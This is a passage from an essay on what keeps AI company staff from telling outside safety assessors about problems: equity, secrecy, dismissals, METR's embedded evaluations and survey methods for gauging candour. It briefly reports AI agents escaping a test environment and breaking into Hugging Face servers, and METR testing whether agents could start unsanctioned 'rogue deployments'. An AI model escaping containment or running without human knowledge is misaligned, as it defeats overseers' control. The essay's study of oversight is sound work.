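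Kokotajlo faced something like the first row and refused anyway. Someone who sees a 1% chance of being heard would have to value the resulting change at more than $200 million to refuse on expected value alone. That figure is absurd for a skipped valve check, but someone who believes the technology could kill everyone may easily reach it. Employees at AI companies have unusually strong reasons to stay silent, but some also have unusually strong reasons to speak.

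### Studies of options and shared rewards

The OpenAI case involves only one company's threats, so it can't show how often equity keeps people quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) comes closer to an answer by studying US companies accused of misreporting their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

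We would expect this if options discourage employees from speaking up, whether or not managers intend them to. But the researchers couldn't assign options at random, so the pattern could have other causes. A company with inflated accounts looks successful, and successful companies tend to be generous with options. Their employees may also be less suspicious while the share price is rising. The study could include only companies that somebody eventually accused, so it missed any whose misconduct stayed hidden.

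There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying the result to safety interviews. Whistleblowing is a bigger step for an employee than answering an assessor's question. Options can also be more sensitive to bad news than the equity many AI employees hold. If shares trade at $100, a 10% fall wipes out the gain from immediately exercising an option to buy at $90. Anthropic employees' options had an average exercise price of $2.91, according to Cameron, so a 10% fall from the first day's closing price would reduce that gain by only slightly more than 10%.

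Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a shared reward. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had one person roll a die in private and report the number, then had a partner do the same. Both earned money only if their numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. In *Incentives for Dishonesty* (2020), Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues varied how they paid professional internal auditors, whose job is to report what their colleagues get wrong. Some auditors misreported when the pay scheme rewarded it.

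These experiments suggest that people lie more readily when the lie also benefits somebody else, and that professional training doesn't fully prevent it. They can't show how often employees hide safety problems. The participants told outright lies for small sums, and their lies put nobody in danger. Leaving a skipped test out of an answer feels milder than lying, but the employee has much more money at stake and somebody could get hurt. These higher stakes could make her more or less honest than the participants.

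### The staff letter of November 2023

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Staff had been waiting for a tender offer that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the offer in doubt.

At least three explanations fit the signatures, and each predicts something different about who would sign and when.

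| Explanation | Why an employee would sign | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Thinks the board was wrong, or that the company will collapse without Altman | A secret ballot gives much the same result |
| Money | Wants the tender offer to go ahead | Staff with little vested equity sign less often |
| Peer pressure | Colleagues can see who hasn't signed | Reluctant staff sign only once most of their team has |

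Nobody held a secret ballot, and comparing groups wouldn't reveal much, because when more than nine in ten people sign, every group's signing rate is close to the maximum. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. An engineer might sincerely believe that the board was destroying the company and also have $3 million at stake, and she might not know herself which mattered more.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Piper notes that he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, so his signature may have reflected a real change of mind. Helen Toner, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, said later that staff believed the company would fall apart unless he returned and that some were afraid to go against him. She was a party to the dispute, but her account is plausible. Threatening to leave was also less risky than it looked, because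 Microsoft had offered to hire everyone.

The letter is reasonable evidence that most staff preferred Altman's return to the alternative they faced that week, but poor evidence of whether they trusted him on safety, which it didn't address. An assessor shouldn't treat it as 700 favourable interviews. A few dozen private interviews a month later, after the immediate crisis had passed, would have been more useful.

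### Secrecy between teams and a handful of employers

AI companies also keep secrets from their own staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times described "information tenting" at OpenAI, under which people working on a sensitive model could discuss it in shared offices only with others on the project. This protects valuable methods from spies and competitors, but it affects testimony in two ways.

Employees who haven't been told about confidential work can't report on it. If one says she doesn't know how the company tested a new model, she may be candid, and an assessor could mistake her answer for evasion. Employees who do know are easier to identify, because anything specific they say could have come from only a few people. If only twelve people know about a shortened test, an employee who mentions it has fewer colleagues to hide among than the fourteen people the technician needed.

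Leak investigations increase the fear of talking to outsiders. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he sent the board about the company's security. OpenAI replied that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Whoever is right, a colleague who reads both accounts may hesitate to discuss safety with any outsider, including an assessor the company invited.

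Companies need to guard against leaks through assessors. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend logging which files outside reviewers read, and describe escorts as another way to protect sensitive material. They also list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle. These two concerns conflict if a company applies document security to interviews. A log of files is harmless to interviewees, but a manager could use a log of who met the reviewer, or an escort waiting outside the interview room, to work out who might have criticised the company. The company can log file access without logging interviews or posting escorts outside them.

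The small number of employers makes being caught more damaging. A specialist in training the largest models may have only five or six realistic employers, whose researchers know each other and have often worked together. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A manager at one company can privately ask a former colleague at another about an applicant, and a remark like "brilliant, but she talks to outsiders" would not appear in any file a lawyer could obtain.

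However, these few employers compete fiercely for experienced people. An engineer sidelined by one company might have three offers within a month, and may be able to criticise it safely from a rival. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a federal court that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of OpenAI's practices. Markov presumably could not have said this comfortably as an OpenAI employee, but his job at a competitor is a reason to look for documents or other witnesses before relying on his account.

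The small labour market probably frightens people most when they are junior, depend on one senior person's recommendation, or need an employer to sponsor their visa. Famous researchers have much less to fear from it.

### Wealth and public dissent

Money can also make people braver. A researcher who has sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose her job, and losing another $2 million would hurt her far less than it would hurt someone with little else. This only works if she can already spend the money, because unsold equity ties her to the company.

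Anthropic's public listing let staff sell some of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the filing capped these sales at 10% of the restricted shares held by staff, officers and directors other than the founders. More shares may become saleable on four later dates, the last of them in early February 2027. An assessor who can choose when to interview people should do so soon after one of these dates, or soon after a tender offer at a private company, because in the weeks beforehand everyone with shares to sell has a reason to hope that no bad news comes out.

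Going public, however, creates a new reason for caution. The law generally bars employees from trading on important information that investors don't have. If an engineer tells an assessor about a serious hidden flaw and sells shares the next week, the interview notes could help prove that she knew. The assessor should expect some people to avoid the subject for this reason, which is unrelated to their managers.

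According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly expressed concern that AI workers were putting money before mission, and the company asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but candidates who want the job can guess the answer the company wants.

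Many AI company employees have spoken publicly in 2026 despite all this. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a round of warnings in February, some from people who resigned in protest. In July, nearly 1,400 employees signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its pace, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

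Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance below 10% over the next decade. He also said the company had no plan for handling superintelligence. He soon added that Anthropic, in its own risk report, considered the danger from present systems small.

These statements show that equity and secrecy don't silence everyone, and that at least one large AI company sometimes tolerates current staff speaking very bluntly. They don't show how the rest behave. Fortune's (2026) report on Coxon's resignation quotes the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If that is right, the most worried people tend to be those with the largest equity holdings, and an assessor who talks mainly to recent hires will underestimate the concern.

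### Why reporters may hear more than assessors

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. A safety culture assessor would want to know about these concerns.

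OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

Mills's sources were people familiar with the internal debates, not a random sample of staff, so we can't use the report to estimate what share of employees have these fears. It appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when staff still couldn't sell most of their shares and bad news could have lowered the price. Any sources who held Anthropic shares were therefore taking a financial risk by speaking, and apparently thought it was worth taking.

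Part of the explanation is that reporters and assessors find people differently. Suppose 25 of a company's 5,000 employees are willing to describe such fears to an outsider. A reporter who spends months looking may find most of them, or they may contact her. An assessor who draws 50 names at random has a more than 75% chance of missing all 25, so hearing no such fears would not show that nobody has them. Letting people volunteer in addition to the random sample would fix much of the problem.

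Employees also have better reasons to talk to a reporter than to an assessor. They choose the time and place, nobody at work approves their absence, and the company didn't hire the reporter. They also have a much better chance of being heard through publication than through a report to managers who may already know about the problem. OpenAI had kept its exit terms for years but withdrew them six days after Piper's article, which showed anyone watching that publicity works. An assessor would have to offer something similar, such as a guarantee that the findings will reach the board or the public.

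People who resign have usually given up their unvested equity and their manager's goodwill before they say anything, so they have less to lose by speaking publicly than a colleague who wants to stay. Assessors can therefore benefit from interviewing people who left in the past year or two, although leavers' knowledge goes out of date and they may be angrier than those who stayed.

Employees may also find it easier to talk about AI risk in public than to tell an assessor about problems at work. Amodei has predicted that "something will go wrong with someone's AI system", so an Anthropic employee who warns about AI in general is repeating what the chief executive says. But naming the director who cut a safety test from six weeks to nine days accuses a particular person, who may sit two desks away, and perhaps only twelve people could have been the source. An employee might post about human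 extinction under her own name and still tell the assessor that testing on her team is "pretty solid".

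## Employees who speak to outside evaluators at AI companies

Some AI companies have started to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, working space and access similar to an employee's. So far these evaluators have mostly studied how dangerous the companies' models are and how much AI is speeding up research, not safety culture. But some of their evidence comes from talking to staff, and an engineer who would hide a shortened safety test from a culture assessor may well hide it from an embedded evaluator too.

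The two kinds of assessment also overlap. Suppose a company tells an evaluator that its software flags suspicious behaviour by AI agents and that staff review every alert. The evaluator can inspect the software, but he may need an employee to tell him that her team stopped reading most of the alerts in March because there were too many. Her admission would change his estimate of the risk, and a safety culture assessor would want to hear it too.

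### Two proposals for interviewing staff

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. In the least demanding version, the reviewer sees only material such as organisation charts and published policies. A more ambitious version adds internal reports and interviews with staff. Interviews can reveal things an organisation chart doesn't show, for example that a committee that must approve every launch usually gets the test results an hour before it votes.

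One paper cites earlier research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with upper management. It suggests that companies reduce the difficulties of such reviews, including self-censorship, by using methods from auditing, such as dividing up and monitoring the reviewers' duties, appointing an internal liaison, and choosing a competent reviewer.

A competent reviewer should be better at noticing evasions. The other two measures protect secrets and save time, but they could make employees more guarded. For example, a liaison who arranges every meeting knows who attended. The company can avoid this by having the liaison handle documents and equipment while the reviewer arranges the interviews.

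Homewood and colleagues also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version of the review under a nondisclosure agreement. People who spoke to the reviewer could then see whether their testimony had reached the report, which would help counter the belief that speaking up is useless. However, coworkers are the readers most likely to recognise who said what. The reviewer would therefore have to hide speakers' identities from them, which is harder than hiding them from the public.

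*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a more hostile setting, in which a state may be trying to hide that it has broken an agreement. It describes six largely independent ways to check. Three involve hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and intelligence work. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and note precedents for them, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie.

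Hiding something gets harder as more people know about it. Suppose 20 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of giving it away in an interview. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A government could lower that chance by picking loyal staff and rehearsing their answers.

This method suits questions with one right answer, such as whether a training run took place, but it works less well for culture. If 20 employees disagree about whether their director listens to criticism, they may all be telling the truth, because he may listen to some of them and not others. Most employees who hold back in a culture interview also aren't part of a conspiracy, so they need to be protected more than they need to be cross-examined. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help interviewers but could be abused. Even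 without abuse, it would be a bad idea in a culture assessment, because few people would speak freely while attached to a lie detector.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

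Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to a wide range of non-public information, including how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft one week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. A company could leave silently at any point until it approved the use of its information. It could also redact non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

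METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement calls. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.

A culture assessor who left out every claim they couldn't defend would lose a lot of good evidence, though that standard is usually right elsewhere. An engineer's account of how her director reacted to a warning is rarely solid enough to defend against the director's denial, but it may still be the most revealing thing anyone says. METR also mentions losing "interesting pieces of color" to redaction. That is a minor loss in a study of model capabilities, but in a study of culture, a detail like the blue and white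 hats at the British nuclear site can be a key finding.

Readers also can't tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot and then left. The possibility that a company will withdraw without public notice gives its employees less reason to speak. For example, a hypothetical engineer might think her account has a 20% chance of bringing about a change if METR publishes it. If she also sees a 25% chance that her company will withdraw and, if it stays, a 50% chance that it will redact her account, the chance of a change falls to 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 7.5%. Her risk of reprisal doesn't fall with it, because people at the company may already have read her account in the private report.

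A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of the pilot, but it was somewhat less true by the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly promised to work with outside evaluators and withdrawing would have been embarrassing.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned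 conclusions.

Anthropic also thinks that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator without shares at least won't lose money from bad news about the company, unlike most of the people interviewed.

METR published its first results from this work on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR also reviewed employee surveys and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

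METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Employees who withheld information could hardly have distorted the estimate of speed, because it comes from benchmark scores. Staff accounts may have had more influence on the 80% figure, which is a judgement about causes.

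In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among other reasons, it cited the small sample, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and METR's previous research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. These reasons mostly concern whether staff can answer accurately, rather than whether they are afraid to. A researcher may sincerely believe that AI has doubled her output and be wrong. An evaluator can check by asking her to go through last week's tasks one by one, but that won't help with a colleague who is afraid to mention a shortened safety test.

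METR had interviewed Anthropic employees before. For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such employees are well informed, but they may have built or approved the safeguards the evaluator is asking about.

Fifteen interviews is close to the 16 that Britain's nuclear regulator suggests as a rough guide for a narrow study. Fifteen can be enough to learn how a team works, but not to show that a problem doesn't exist. If one employee in twenty had seen someone cut a safety test short, a random sample of fifteen would have a 46% chance of including none of those employees.

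With only fifteen interviewees, a manager could also guess who made a comment. Suppose an evaluator's report attributes a criticism to "one interviewee", and the manager knows who all fifteen were. A random guess would have a 6.7% chance of being right, just below the 7.5% at which the technician with the unchecked valves would still talk. If the report adds that the interviewee works on safety, and only three of the fifteen do, the chance rises to 33%.

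Being embedded can help an evaluator hear more, because over eleven weeks he can have unscheduled conversations and employees can get to know him before deciding how much to tell him. But the familiarity may also make them more careful, as it seems to have done in Mensch and Kandel's study of drug use. And if an employee and the evaluator use company equipment to arrange a private talk, the company may be able to see the messages.

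### What Anthropic could redact

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using its confidential details to speed up their own work.

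METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew much more about what was missing than they did after the pilot. METR could also publish a conclusion that wasn't entirely flattering. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day on similar terms, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

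These terms seem workable for technical evidence but would suit testimony about culture less well, because "any non-public information" covers much more than information that could help a competitor. It would include a remark such as "my director brushes off anyone who raises a risk". An agreement with the same wording would let a company remove such remarks, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic removed any.

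Redaction also exposes an interviewee's remarks to the company, because somebody there has to read a remark before deciding whether to redact it. Even if the remark is never published, it has already reached the people she was worried about. An evaluator could reduce this risk by sending the company only the technical passages for review, without the testimony about managers. If testimony contains a technical secret, the evaluator could paraphrase it before sending it.

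### The request for candid conversations, and OpenAI's agreements

A September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators calls for candid one-to-one talks with staff. METR's earlier pilot was built around models and information that the companies supplied, so it offers little evidence about such talks. The arrangement at Anthropic came closer, with evaluators on site for weeks and about fifteen interviews. But the number of interviews doesn't show how candid they were, which depends on things like whether interviewees spoke alone, whether their managers knew, and whether the company could trace a criticism back to them.

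OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because the assessors are credible and OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge.

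OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he worries that OpenAI is citing the weaker commitment to retreat from the stronger one. He hopes the first phase will lead to full access.

The gap between the pledge and the agreements matters for candour if it limits whom the assessors can meet. An assessor on a narrow project tends to meet the employees the company has assigned to the project, who know that the company can easily trace what they say back to them. An assessor with employee-like access could approach anyone. Having several assessors might still help, because an employee who distrusts one organisation could go to another if the agreements allow it.

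### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Some employees talk to evaluators as part of their job, and OpenAI dismissed one of them around the start of October 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR reported in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

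OpenAI dismissed Korbak along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on its Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes statements from both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several violations of its information-handling policies, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

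On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies as it went along. Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his own managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

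By her account, Wang's case had nothing to do with evaluators. OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

The next day, OpenAI said publicly that the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also denied that it had abandoned its safety commitment.

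| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They violated policies on sensitive information |
| Were the rules clear? | Not in the Hugging Face investigation, where policies were still developing | Yes |
| Was contact with METR a reason? | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | It has not linked the dismissals to METR |
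| Did they leak to the press? | They deny being the source of an article in The Information about the monitoring of a new model | It has not given details of the alleged violations |

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees and accused them of breaking its rules, but did not publicly explain how. Korbak's duties included talking to METR. The real reasons for the dismissals remain in dispute, as does whether anyone broke a rule that was clear at the time.

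OpenAI could have been justified in dismissing one of the three employees but not the others. This is easy to miss because the company's statement and the letter both treat them as a group.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed up METR, among other assessors, about six weeks later. This is some evidence that OpenAI isn't generally hostile to outside evaluation, but it doesn't settle why Korbak lost his job. A company can want an evaluator's report and still object to how an employee talks to the evaluator. OpenAI may have good grounds for objecting if Korbak passed on something he shouldn't have.

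Records could settle much of the dispute. Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers should both have left a trace. Someone both sides trust could read those records in private within a few days. For now, staff at OpenAI have to choose between two accounts without seeing the evidence for either.

### What an invited employee could infer

Suppose OpenAI now invites an engineer to an interview with METR. She might think the company punished Korbak for being too open with an evaluator, in which case she should say as little as possible. Or she might think he broke a clear rule, in which case she is fairly safe if she knows and follows it. Or the rules may have been unclear, and the company settled their meaning afterwards. In that case, nobody meant to punish openness, but she still can't tell which of her answers might later count as a violation.

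She has reason to keep quiet even if she doesn't believe the worst of the company, because both the first and third explanations make speaking risky and she may not be able to rule out either. The letter reports that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until then. This is the researchers' impression rather than a measurement, and people who have just lost their jobs are likely to hear from sympathetic colleagues. But such fear would be a reasonable response to not knowing which explanation is true.

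Without deciding who was right, she could learn from the case that having talks with evaluators in her job description may not protect her. Her manager's approval may not protect her either, because Balesni says he kept his managers informed.

She could also overestimate her own risk. A technical contact in the middle of an investigation may exchange hundreds of messages with an evaluator, often quickly, while an interviewee answers questions for an hour. If each message or answer had a 0.1% chance of containing something the company later objected to, the chance of at least one objection would be about 39% over 500 messages and about 4% over 40 interview answers. The technical contact may therefore be in much more danger than the interviewees, and needs clearer protection.

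### Terms an employee would need in advance

An employee first needs written permission. Korbak and OpenAI might have had less to argue about if a document had set out what Korbak could tell METR. For an interviewee, the release described in the discussion of nondisclosure agreements would be enough. A technical contact needs more, because new questions come up every day. The company should name someone to answer the contact's questions about what they may share, promise an answer within a working day, and let them keep a copy of it. It should also promise to judge the contact by the rules that applied when they spoke. Korbak and colleagues asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

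Written permission to speak doesn't help much if a manager can see who used it and quietly retaliate. The company should therefore have no record of who spoke. It can give the evaluator a full staff list and let him choose whom to interview, contact them on his own equipment, and meet them somewhere employees visit for other reasons. Only he would keep the list of interviewees. If staff can also contact him first, he will hear from people a small random sample would probably miss.

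Security teams will object, with some reason, to not seeing the list of interviewees, because if a secret leaks they want to know who was in contact with outsiders. But they can still restrict and log the evaluator's access to files. If they have specific evidence that a leak came from an interview, they could ask an independent person to examine the list for them. Some leaks will still be harder to trace, and the company will have to decide whether honest answers are worth that.

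Third, she needs a way to settle disputes about sensitive details without anyone looking for the person who revealed them. If the company finds a training method in the draft report and wants it removed, it should ask the evaluator, who can remove the passage without discussing its source. If they disagree about whether a detail is sensitive, an independent expert whom both accepted beforehand can decide. The company's right to redact should also match its stated purpose. If the purpose is to keep secrets from competitors, the agreement should cover technical and commercial secrets, not all non-public information.

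Somebody outside the company has to enforce the ban on reprisal. Whistleblower laws probably don't cover most of what an employee would tell a private evaluator, and the evaluator is poorly placed to enforce the ban itself. METR, for example, could publish a complaint or refuse to come back, but it can't give anyone their job back, and it has admitted that its relationships with companies affect its judgement calls.

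An arbitrator could do better if the company agreed in advance to obey the ruling. An employee who suspected reprisal would bring the case herself, and the arbitrator could read personnel files, IT records and messages in private. The company would have to show that it would have treated her the same way if she had never spoken to the evaluator. If it couldn't, the arbitrator could order it to reinstate or compensate her, including for any lost equity.

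This would also protect a company that had acted properly. OpenAI may have evidence against the three researchers that it can't publish without revealing secrets or embarrassing other people. An arbitrator could review it and announce only the outcome, and staff would learn more from that than from another statement by either side. An employee who talked to METR and stole a file the next day could still lose her job, because the company could easily show that it would have dismissed her anyway.

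The terms work better together. The technician in the earlier example had an expected loss of $5,000 from reprisal and an expected gain of $2,000 from speaking. If an arbitrator would reverse two out of three reprisals and fully compensate her, her expected loss would fall to about $1,670. Adding the $500 she would pay to avoid the discomfort of speaking brings the total to about $2,170, still slightly more than she expects to gain. If keeping the interview list away from the company also halved her chance of being identified, the expected loss from reprisal would fall to about $830 and the total to about $1,330, so she would talk.

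A company might reasonably try these terms first in a single evaluation with a dozen or so interviews. It should give staff the documents a week or two before sending the first invitation, so that they have time to decide whether they believe the terms and to show them to a lawyer if they want to.

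## Estimating how much employees are holding back

Some employees will stay guarded even with good terms in place. An assessor who hears no safety concerns in ten interviews has to judge whether the organisation is sound or its staff are afraid to speak up.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to do this:

**odds of soundness after an interview = odds before × (chance of silence if sound ÷ chance of silence if unsound)**

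Suppose an interviewee in a sound organisation has a 90% chance of raising no concern, since one person in ten complains about something anyway. In an unsound organisation where everyone is candid, the chance is 30%. Each interview without a concern then triples the odds that the organisation is sound.

If only one in five employees of the unsound organisation is candid, and the rest say nothing regardless of what they know, the probability of silence there rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86, which is almost the same as in the sound organisation.

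| | Everyone is candid | One in five is candid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence in the unsound organisation | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| One silent interview multiplies the odds of soundness by | 3 | 1.05 |
| Ten silent interviews multiply them by | 59,049 | 1.6 |
| One voiced concern multiplies the odds of unsoundness by | 7 | 1.4 |

An assessor who began with even odds would be almost certain of soundness after ten silent interviews in the first case, but only 61% sure in the second. Where people are afraid, one voiced concern cancels out about seven silent interviews.

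The second column assumes that people in the sound organisation aren't afraid to speak. If unjustified fear kept four in five of them quiet too, ten silent interviews would multiply the odds by 3.7, which is still very little evidence for ten hours of interviewing.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, once we know whether the organisation is sound, one person's silence doesn't change the probability of another's. Shared fear breaks this assumption. Suppose that in half of unsound organisations a recent dismissal has silenced everyone, and in the other half everyone is candid. The chance that any one person stays silent is then 0.65, and multiplying ten ratios of 0.9 to 0.65 would favour soundness by 26 to 1. But all ten people would stay silent in about 50% of unsound organisations and only 35% of sound ones, because in a sound organisation somebody usually mentions something. Ten silent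 interviews would therefore be mild evidence that the organisation is unsound.

### Checking answers against known facts

An assessor can estimate how many people are candid by asking about something and comparing the answers with records. Political scientists did this with voters after a referendum on an anti-abortion "personhood" measure. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the sample had voted no, but only 40% admitted it when asked directly. If nobody falsely claimed to have voted no, about six in ten of the no voters were candid.

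Suppose a site's own investigation shows that ten of an assessor's 16 interviewees worked on shifts that missed valve checks in March. When the assessor asks about missed checks, three of the ten mention them, which suggests that about 30% are candid on this subject. If two of the 16 also report a problem that appears in no record, the assessor can divide two by 0.3 and guess that about seven know of it. But because the 30% estimate is based on only ten people, the candid share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the number who know of the problem could be anywhere from three to all 16.

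The 30% may also be too high for secrets, because people are probably more willing to discuss what the company has already written down. Or it may be too low, if some of the ten never noticed the missed checks. Even so, a report that gives this range is more useful than one that records "two isolated comments".

Asking people what they have seen, as well as what they have done or suffered, can also reveal a gap. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 1,500 Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% reported witnessing physical harassment but only 1% reported experiencing it. The gap is a good reason to ask both questions, but it doesn't measure concealment, because twenty people on a crowded factory floor can see the same slap.

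### Questions that give the speaker deniability

Some survey designs mix random noise into the answers, so that no single answer proves anything but the total is still informative.

The oldest method is randomised response, which Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* (1965). Each respondent gets a spinner. On the valve crew, it would point to "I have signed for a check nobody did" with probability p, and to "I have never signed for a check nobody did" with probability 1 − p. The technician spins it where the interviewer can't see, and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether the statement it points to is true of her.

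Let t be the share of people who have signed falsely and y the share who answer "yes". People answer "yes" either because they have signed and the spinner picked the first statement, or because they haven't and it picked the second:

**y = t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)**

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

**t = (y − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)**

With p at 0.75 and a true rate of 20%, "yes" answers from people who signed falsely make up 15% of all answers, and "yes" answers from people who didn't make up 20%. The assessor sees 35% and recovers the true rate as (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 20%. Someone who answered "yes" has a 43% chance of having signed falsely, which is higher than the crew's overall 20% but far from proof. Setting p nearer to 0.5 protects people better but gives the assessor less information, and at exactly 0.5 the answers give none.

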